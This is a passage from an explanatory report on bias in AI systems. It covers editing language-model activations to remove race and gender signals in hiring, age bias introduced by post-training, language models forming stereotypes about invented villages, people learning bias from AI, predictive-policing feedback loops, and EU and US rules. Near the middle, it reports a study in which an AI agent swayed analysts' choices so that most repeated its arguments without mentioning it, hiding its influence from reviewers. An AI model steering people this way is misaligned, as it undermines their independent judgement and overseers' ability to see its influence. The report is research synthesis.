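Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. If race is one of these concepts, texts about Black and white people will tend to lie at different positions along its direction, and a developer can edit the position.

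To find the direction, the researchers gave the model short invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged its activity for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, scaled the result so that unusually variable numbers would not dominate, and set its length to 1. They then calculated the point halfway between the two groups:

midpoint = (average position of group A + average position of group B) ÷ 2

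Whenever the model reads a new CV, the program measures where its activity lies along the direction and moves it to the midpoint:

new activity = old activity − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about white people have an average position of 5 and texts about Black people an average of 3. The midpoint is 4. If a CV produces activity at 3.2, the program adds 0.8 times the direction, and if another produces activity at 5.5, it subtracts 1.5 times the direction. Both end up at 4, so later calculations can't use this direction to tell them apart. Information about skills stays the same as long as the model represents it in other directions. The program does this for both race and gender, in every layer and for every piece of the text.

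Setting the position to zero would be simpler. That worked for two of the models but left Google's two Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, zero would be far outside the range the model normally produces, while 4 is well within it.

The repair reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked on CVs in which only the college indicated the candidate's race, even though the researchers had found the direction using names and explicit descriptions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two models' scores fell by less than half a percentage point. The larger Gemma 3 model's score fell by 1.1 points and the smaller one's by 3.7. Where the models had not been biased, the repair changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

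This is strong evidence that technical repair can work. Karvonen and Marks built the edit from one set of texts and tested it on another, with different companies and rules, and it kept working where instructions had failed. Debiased X-ray models, by contrast, often lost their fairness at a new hospital, and older methods for editing word embeddings left gender associations that others could recover. The edited language models may also retain some information about race, but the decisions Karvonen and Marks measured became nearly equal.

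### Who can make the repair, and what it equalises

The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the four open models. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can likewise test it for bias but cannot edit it. The employer must either persuade the developer to make the edit or switch to an open model.

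The repair also makes a model fair only if fairness means giving the same answer to the same CV whatever the name. That is close to what American employment law requires of an individual decision, but it doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose that Black applicants have had fewer internships because employers offered them fewer. A repaired model that rewards internships will still select them less often, and it could fail the four-fifths test even if its gap on Karvonen and Marks's measure is zero. Somebody who wanted to compensate for those lost internships might prefer the unrepaired model. The experiment can't settle which policy is fairer, but it lets an employer see which one its software follows.

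It is also unclear whether the repair would work for dialect, which Karvonen and Marks did not test. The direction they found carried over from names to colleges, which is encouraging. But Hofmann and colleagues found that open associations with African Americans could improve while associations with their dialect stayed the same, which suggests that a model may represent the two separately. If so, an applicant could gain from the name on their CV but lose from the wording of their cover letter. A developer could look for a dialect direction using pairs of tweets, then run the hiring test with cover letters.

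### Newer models and the bias against older applicants

Not all earlier research found a preference for Black and female candidates. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job, and found that the models tended to favour white applicants. The difference could come from the models or from the task, so an employer shouldn't assume the direction of the bias before testing.

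Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models released in 2025 or later. They gave each model a job vacancy and two applicants and asked which applicant to call back. They signalled race, gender and age by changing one applicant's name and graduation year. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations. Most of the models favoured Black and female applicants, so that part of Karvonen and Marks's result held up in newer models and a different test.

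The most consistent bias was against older applicants, which Karvonen and Marks had not examined. All ten post-trained models called back applicants over 45 less often than those under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Bone and colleagues also tested each model before post-training, and found that post-training reduced older applicants' chances by an average of 3.6 points. In IBM's Granite 4, the gap grew from zero to 10 points.

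The same training made the models better at judging applicants. How well applicants' skills, degrees and past job titles matched the vacancy accounted for 9.3% of the variation in decisions before post-training and 16.5% after it. In OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its intermediate versions, both the largest improvement and the increase in age bias came from the stage that tunes the model on example answers. A developer who skipped that stage to avoid the added age bias would therefore lose much of the improvement.

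Employers that use different models may also reject the same people, as the game-based hiring models did. Bone and colleagues measured the share of applicants who lost most of their comparisons under at least nine of the ten models. If the models had chosen at random, the share would have been about 1%. It was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The researchers used the same CVs for every group, so only the signals of age, race and gender could produce differences between groups.

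Karvonen and Marks's edit would have left this bias in place, because it changes only the model's directions for race and gender. A developer could add a direction for age, but would first have to think of checking for age bias. Reducing one bias can also worsen others that the technique does not target, as Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) found when they tested four debiasing techniques on ten models in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*

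Average scores can hide discrimination even against groups that everyone thinks to check. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the same evidence of ability counted more for some groups than for others. Suppose a famous employer on a CV adds ten points to a man's score and four to a woman's, while a relevant degree adds four to a man's and ten to a woman's. Men and women could have the same average score, but a woman with the famous employer and no degree would still score lower than an otherwise identical man.

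Neither of these hiring studies tried Karvonen and Marks's repair, which edits a model's internal activity. Newer models show the same problem, but the evidence that the repair solves it still comes mainly from the original four models.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

An auditor can look up race, gender and age in the law, but not every group a model might be biased about. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can also form biases about made-up groups, which can't appear as groups in any training data. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, used a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people.

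The player advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, and one applicant from each village. The player picks an applicant, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

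The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Wu and colleagues measured how far players sorted the villages into different types:

stratification = 2 − average entropy

Entropy here measures how evenly a village's hires are spread over the four types of job. It is 2 if they are spread equally and 0 if they all have the same type of job, so a stratification of 0 means no sorting and 2 means complete sorting. If each village's hires were split equally between two types, stratification would be 1.

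| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because a few dozen hires rarely come out perfectly even. The leading models sorted equal groups more than people did.

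For example, suppose the first doctor hired is a Tufa, who succeeds, as nine in ten would. At the next vacancy, the player knows of one successful Tufa and nothing about the other groups, so another Tufa looks like the safest choice. After ten such vacancies, the player has seen about nine Tufa doctors succeed but has tried no doctors from anywhere else, and so has no evidence that an Aima would be worse. Conversely, if the first Weki lawyer fails, the player may never hire another and so never find out that the failure was chance.

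*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) had already used exploration, the psychological term for trying unfamiliar options, to explain how people form stereotypes. Each choice is sensible given what the player has seen, but it also determines what the player sees next. The villages also ended up in different jobs each time Wu and colleagues restarted the game, so the models were not reacting to the names.

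The models arguably did nothing wrong under the rules, since any way of filling the 40 jobs earns 36 points on average and they had no reason to spread the jobs around. Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the villages really differed. Each village was the best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 75% to 85% at the others. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a type of job 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. A careful statistician would also struggle to detect such small differences from so few hires, so this isn't good evidence that the models learn badly, but the beliefs they formed were little more accurate than guesses.

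Newer and larger models sorted the villages more than older and smaller ones from the same families. When the models answered without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's stratification was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Newer and larger models do better on BBQ, a standard test of familiar stereotypes, so a developer that relied on BBQ would report progress while this other bias got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models track past results more closely, which usually helps but does harm when the results are mostly luck.

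Most hiring software doesn't get feedback within seconds on whether a hire worked out, so the game exaggerates how quickly such a bias could form. The game is closer to an AI agent that keeps a memory and makes many similar decisions. An employer that followed the agent's advice would end up with a workforce actually sorted by village, and its records could then be used to train the next model.

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. In the original game, neither written reasoning nor a setting that makes a model's choices more random made much difference. Giving the models information about individuals helped more. In a similar game about where to resettle refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42. Telling the models to be fair worked only sometimes.

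The most effective remedy was to change the goal by adding an explicit reward for diversity to the instructions. Almost every model then spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would, though Gemini remained biased. An employer that rents a model can use this remedy, because it doesn't require finding a direction for "Tufa" inside the model. But someone has to specify which groups the reward covers. If success rates differ between groups, for instance because one village has worse schools, rewarding diversity can reduce the number of successful hires, and whoever writes the instructions has to decide how large a reduction to accept.

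## How people and AI systems strengthen each other's bias

The language models in the four-village game became biased because their own choices determined what they saw next. Systems can get worse in a similar way after release. People who work with a biased system may pick up its bias, and the system's decisions may produce the records that developers use to train the next version. Most evidence that people learn bias from AI comes from laboratory experiments, and most evidence that systems distort their own training data comes from mathematics and simulation. There are fewer studies of real use, and some of them are encouraging.

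### Learning a bias from a model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. The experiments had 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers could measure this bias exactly because every set had a right answer. It is a statistical bias, since it affects no social group.

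The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. Noise in the answers was the likely reason. The participants were right only 63% of the time, so the model could gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer, as with the blurred pictures of cooks. The researchers tested this explanation by training the model on artificial labels with the same three-point lean towards sad. The model's lean stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it called every set sad when they were otherwise random.

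Then 50 new people did the task with the model. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. In a parallel experiment, a second group of people took the model's place and studied the first group's answers before judging new sets.

| Share of sets called "more sad" | With a model | With people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Model or second group, after learning from the first | 65% | 55% |
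| New participants, working alone | 50% | 51% |
| New participants, while seeing the others' answers | 56% | 51% |

The 56% is an average over six rounds. By the last round, the people working with the model answered "more sad" 61% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias rather than just copying the model's answers.

People also trusted the model more. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the model disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. To find out whether the label or the answers mattered, the researchers told some participants that the model's answers came from a person. The share of "more sad" answers still rose, but only to 55%, the same as when people saw human answers labelled as AI. A biased model therefore had more influence both because its bias was stronger and because people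 believed the answers came from AI.

The same process can improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised theirs by only about 2 points. But they underestimated its effect, believing that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more when the two had influenced them equally.

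Glickman and Sharot also tested a social bias, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. It showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

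These experiments are good evidence that people can learn bias from AI, but they cover only one cycle of the feedback loop. Nobody trained a second model on the answers of people influenced by the first, so the experiments don't show how much the bias would grow over repeated cycles. They also don't show how long the effect lasts. Someone who glances at a few pictures of financial managers may forget them by the next day, but people who use image generators at work will keep seeing more.

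### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

AI can influence people more directly when they use it to screen job applicants, because they see its recommendation before deciding. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth had a CV written for a different job. Anyone who avoided this unsuitable candidate had to favour one racial group by picking two people from it and only one from the other.

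Each participant first chose without advice. In later rounds, participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias by running CVs through three real language models, and also reversed it to favour the other group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates | Chance that participants favoured white candidates |
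|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. They had no significant racial preference without the AI's advice, so the advice made their decisions more biased.

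These figures are hard to apply to real hiring because the candidates were so similar. When two people are equally suitable, following a recommendation is a reasonable tiebreaker. Recruiters might resist more if the AI recommended someone plainly worse. The participants were also online volunteers with no stake in the result, and the researchers discarded the 15% of original trials in which they picked the candidate with the wrong CV. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible to get.

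The researchers also tested whether taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates would reduce the effect. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links race with social status, and employers often use such tests in bias training. Participants who took it first chose candidates who ran against the usual stereotypes about 13% more often. This is weak evidence for the training, because no comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant. The detectable effect was on which race people favoured for which type of job, across all kinds of advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting biased AI.

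A low opinion of the AI protected participants from its bias only in some cases. Those who called its advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as white men in high-status jobs. When the severe bias reversed the stereotype, their choices changed by 49%. People may be able to discount a bias they recognise, but bias in a new model can take an unfamiliar form.

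### Leaving the final decision to a person

Employers commonly keep a person in charge of the final decision as a safeguard. In a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people cannot adequately identify and correct bias. It still supports keeping people in the process, since a person can be held accountable and can respond to unusual cases.

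Professionals seem to have the same difficulty as volunteers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. They often rejected it, then, but a useful reviewer would reject biased advice more often than fair advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Commission, adds that using a fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it. In this experiment, then, making the AI fair reduced bias more than relying on people to review its advice.

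Reviewers' accounts of their decisions may not reveal how an AI influenced them. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 expert data analysts worked with an AI agent on decisions that had two defensible answers. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured. They chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The choices concerned methods of analysis, not race or gender, but an auditor who relied on the analysts' explanations would still have missed most of the agent's influence.

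People who monitor an algorithm can also fail to intervene when it is most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. People who do overrule an algorithm can add their own bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a study of sentencing in which race helped to predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. The review also reports that some judges outperformed the algorithm, so a rule against overruling it would prevent good decisions as well as biased ones.

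Studies of real decisions in child protection agencies give more reason for optimism. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which some of the workers who decide what to investigate could see an algorithm's assessment. Access to it reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) describes a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County in the United States, in which supervisors received a risk score with the ordinary case records. It reports more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

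These trials show that people and algorithms can make better decisions together, which fits Glickman and Sharot's result with an accurate algorithm. The trials don't test whether the workers would have noticed a badly biased score. Hospital doctors who had the chance to notice the bias in the score that predicted cost corrected very little of it.

The details of the reviewer's job matter too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may overrule the system, see its limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing the work down. It also recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. An employer could go further and slip such cases into the ordinary workload to measure how many its reviewers catch. This would detect inattention, but finding a bias that appears only in averages would still require comparing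 groups.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

A system can also distort the data it later learns from, even if every person involved follows the rules. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. The officers then find crimes in those places, and their reports go back into the software.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but police start with 52 recorded incidents in North and 48 in South. They send every patrol to the district with more records. Patrols find 20 incidents a month wherever they go, and police record only what patrols find.

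| Month | Records in North | Records in South | Gap | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 48 | 4 | 52% |
| 1 | 72 | 48 | 24 | 60% |
| 2 | 92 | 48 | 44 | 66% |
| 3 | 112 | 48 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 132 | 48 | 84 | 73% |

After four months, North appears from the records to have almost three times as much crime as South. Each new record is accurate, but collecting more months of data makes the overall picture more misleading.

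In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a less extreme rule than sending every patrol to one place. Under this rule, an officer goes to each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. The researchers represented the records as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and adds another ball of the same colour if the officer finds a crime there.

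If the districts have equal crime, North's expected share stays at 52%, but its actual share drifts up or down by chance until it settles. It will usually settle within about five points of 52% if the model starts with 52 and 48 balls, but it could end up almost anywhere if the model starts with only a few. The system never detects that crime is equal because it counts crimes found as crimes committed, without adjusting for how often anyone looked.

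A small real difference in crime has a much larger effect. Suppose that a visit to North finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to South 11% of the time. If *s* is South's share of the patrols, then:

South's share of new records = (s × 0.11) ÷ [s × 0.11 + (1 − s) × 0.10]

When patrols are split evenly, 52.4% of new records come from South, which matches its true share of crime. But those records bring South more patrols. Once South gets 60% of patrols, 62.3% of new records come from there. South's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of patrols, so it eventually gets every patrol.

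### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find, and to discard more of them in places where patrols go often. Suppose that 90% of patrols go to North and 10% to South, and that they find 90 incidents in North and 10 in South. The program keeps a random 10% of North's incidents and 90% of South's, which leaves nine from each. In general, if *p* is North's share of patrols:

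records kept in North = p × crime in North × (1 − p)

records kept in South = (1 − p) × crime in South × p

Both lines contain *p* × (1 − *p*), so their ratio depends only on crime. Another option is to keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

The researchers tested the correction in simulations of two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. One area accounted for 56.7% of the estimated drug use across the two. In the urn model, that area eventually got all the patrols without the correction, but its share settled near 56.7% with it. The correction also worked on a simulated version of PredPol, a widely used commercial program, though the predictions remained noisy. A police force could apply the correction without access to the software's internal workings, because it changes only the input data.

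Reweighting would still need good records of where patrols had gone, and some patrols would have to visit every district. In the table above, nobody visits South, so reweighting cannot reveal what happens there. Police would also have to separate incidents that officers discover from those that residents report. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols in the same way, so the program should not discard them. Adding these reports to the data weakens the feedback, but did not remove it in the Oakland simulations.

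The hardest requirement to meet is that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in North, or if drug dealing there happens on the street instead of indoors, the corrected data will still overstate North's crime. Using only residents' reports introduces another bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, so those districts would get too little protection.

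Even with perfect data, a city would have to decide what its patrols are for. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with a tenth of the crime should get a tenth of the patrols. A city might instead prefer to concentrate on violent crime, or to limit how often police stop people in any one neighbourhood, and the correction cannot determine which aim is right.

### Evidence from real patrols

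Evidence from deployed systems shows parts of the feedback loop, but it is less clear that the gap keeps growing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that American software often predicted far more crime in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. However, the original records could have skewed these predictions without any feedback.

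A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, so it cannot rule out a feedback loop. The trial also compared the software only with the analysts' choices, which may have had a similar bias.

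*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) offers more detailed evidence from an American jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which moved some of the patrol areas. The software kept calculating the old areas without sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare places that officers were told to patrol with similar places that no longer appeared on their maps.

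Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 patrol areas. But they also appeared to increase recorded traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. The racial gap in arrests widened. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell significantly while those of Black people did not, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise.

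These results complicate the urn model, which leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent car thefts, fewer thefts enter the records and the software is less likely to send officers back, so the feedback can correct itself. If patrols produce more traffic records, software that uses those records will send officers back more often. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which types of crime go into the prediction. Leaving out minor offences that police find mainly by looking for them may therefore help more than a sophisticated correction.

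Abandoning predictive policing software might not end the feedback. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared the software with hot spots policing, a simpler method that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. Both developed a bias. The software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities would suggest. A city therefore has to test its own data to know which groups a feedback loop would affect.

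### Generated pictures and text as training data

Developers also collect training data from the web, which now contains a great deal of AI-generated material. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto studied what happens when a model's outputs become training data for later models. They found that the amount of bias amplification depends closely on whether the outputs resemble random samples from the original data.

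If two thirds of the cooks in an image generator's training pictures are women, and two thirds of the cooks it draws are women, it adds pictures with the same ratio to the web, but if it draws every cook as a woman, its pictures make the next training set more skewed than the last.

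## Laws that define bias in different ways

Governments also decide what counts as bias when they regulate AI, and they disagree. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to look for bias in the data behind systems that affect areas such as jobs and schooling. Since 2025 the US federal government has opposed treating unequal results as discrimination, and it regards some attempts to correct them as biased. A law Colorado passed in 2024 would have required companies to guard against discriminatory results, but in 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires companies to explain the decisions they make with software.

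The table compares the three sets of rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | US federal orders | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as bias | Bias likely to harm health, safety or basic rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law forbids | Treating individuals differently by race or sex; building hidden ideological aims into a language model | No definition of its own; older discrimination law still applies |
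| Who must act | Mainly the developer | Federal agencies, and companies that sell them language models | Developers, and organisations that use their systems |
| Evidence required | A documented examination of the data | Vendors' documents, sometimes including bias tests | Notices, explanations and records, but no bias test |
| Who enforces it | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems | Federal agencies, partly through their contracts | The state attorney general |
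| Start date for hiring tools | 2 December 2027 | Already in force | 1 January 2027 |

### The European duty to look for bias

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The developer of such a system must examine its data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which could expose a mistake like the hospital algorithm's use of cost as a measure of illness.

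The Act has no numerical test like the American four-fifths rule. It relies on existing EU equality law, which forbids treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. That law also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An unequal result is therefore a reason to investigate, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is justified.

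To find such a result, a developer needs to know who belongs to which group. But EU privacy law generally forbids organisations from processing data about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, because leaked or misused data can do serious harm. A company that doesn't collect this data may never discover that its system discriminates. The ban does not cover sex, age or nationality, so Amsterdam could compare Dutch and foreign applicants without this problem, but comparing Dutch citizens of different ethnic backgrounds would have been harder.

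The AI Act deals with the dilemma through a narrow exception, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised. A developer may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The developer must record why it needed the sensitive data, limit their reuse, control who sees them and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

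The exception used to cover only developers of high-risk systems. The revised version also covers organisations that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI. The legislators reasoned that bias can come from the way an organisation uses a system, and that a tool outside the high-risk category can still exclude people from public services. They singled out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in predictive policing. The exception permits checks for bias but does not require them, so an employer that buys a hiring tool may decide not to test it for ethnic bias.

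Negotiators also argued about how easy the exception should be for companies to use. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that they restored a requirement that the processing of sensitive data be strictly necessary. This protects people from companies that might use a bias check as an excuse to collect such data. It could also lead a cautious company to skip a useful test because its lawyers are unsure whether a regulator would consider it strictly necessary.

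Two of the safeguards may make good audits harder. If no other party may see the data, a company cannot do what pymetrics did and give its hiring records to outside researchers. The company might still be able to run outsiders' tests itself and send back only the totals, as Amsterdam did. The duty to delete the data means that a developer would need to collect them again to repeat a test, which it may have to do because bias can return, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot. Even when a company is allowed to process the data, people might not provide them. Most pymetrics applicants did not report their race.

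The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the adopted text, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments are now in force. Companies can already use the exception for sensitive data to prepare.

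The delay could permanently exempt some older systems, because the rules cover them only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. A vendor could sell a hiring model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to examine its data under the Act. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

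National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office will supervise some systems itself. It can demand access to those systems, appoint outside experts and impose fines. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can get a developer's documentation through the national authorities. The applicants suing Workday, by contrast, had to seek such documents themselves.

### Equal treatment in federal policy

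American law has long distinguished between treating people differently because of their race and applying a neutral rule that affects groups unequally. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of an employer that requires a high-school diploma, which can exclude more people from some groups than from others. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* reports that the Supreme Court first recognised claims of the second type, known as disparate impact, in 1971, and that Congress wrote them into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991.

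President Trump set out the case against such claims in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order's principle is "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". It holds that the law should treat people as individuals and not as parts of a racial group. According to the order, if a gap between groups can lead to a lawsuit, employers will watch their racial totals and adjust their decisions to even them out. That requires them to consider race, so a law against discrimination ends up causing it. The order also argues that employers give up tests that would have identified the best candidates, which hurts the people whose skills those tests would have revealed.

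The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to review their pending cases. It also told the attorney general to look for grounds to override state laws that impose this kind of liability.

The order overstates how hard these cases are to defend when it describes a nearly insurmountable presumption of guilt. As Potomac Law explains, an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies its policy. The order's argument about incentives is stronger. Defending a selection method in court is expensive, so employers have a reason to avoid gaps between groups even when the method is good. Pymetrics adjusted its models to reach a target ratio between groups. A supporter of the order could call that racial balancing, while pymetrics could reply that each finished model scored everyone the same way.

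An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and the case against Workday has continued. But applicants are now less likely to have the support of a federal agency with powers to investigate.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil-rights groups, argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. The coalition objects that the order pushes agencies to drop cases and to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions that plaintiffs have already won.

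The general argument for judging by outcomes is that intent is hard to prove, and software may have none. A rule against only different treatment would have allowed the hospital algorithm, which didn't use race. Unequal outcomes alone don't prove that a system is unfair, since groups can differ for reasons an employer or hospital didn't cause. But the hospital algorithm's outcomes led researchers to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

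### Accuracy and "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which concerns what language models tell people. He argued that because Americans will increasingly rely on AI to learn and find information, developers should not sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. His first example was an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, a description that fits Gemini's pictures.

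The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, since Trump also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and admit uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality means that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

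The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that includes manipulating how often a model shows people of each race or sex. It therefore counts a diversity intervention as a source of bias, even when the developer intends it to correct bias. Disclosing the intervention can partly resolve this conflict. If Google had published the aim behind Gemini's tuning, it might have met the order's neutrality principle, though pictures of Black Founding Fathers would still have failed the accuracy requirement.

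*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for hidden instructions, details of content filters and the results of bias tests, such as paired questions about political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

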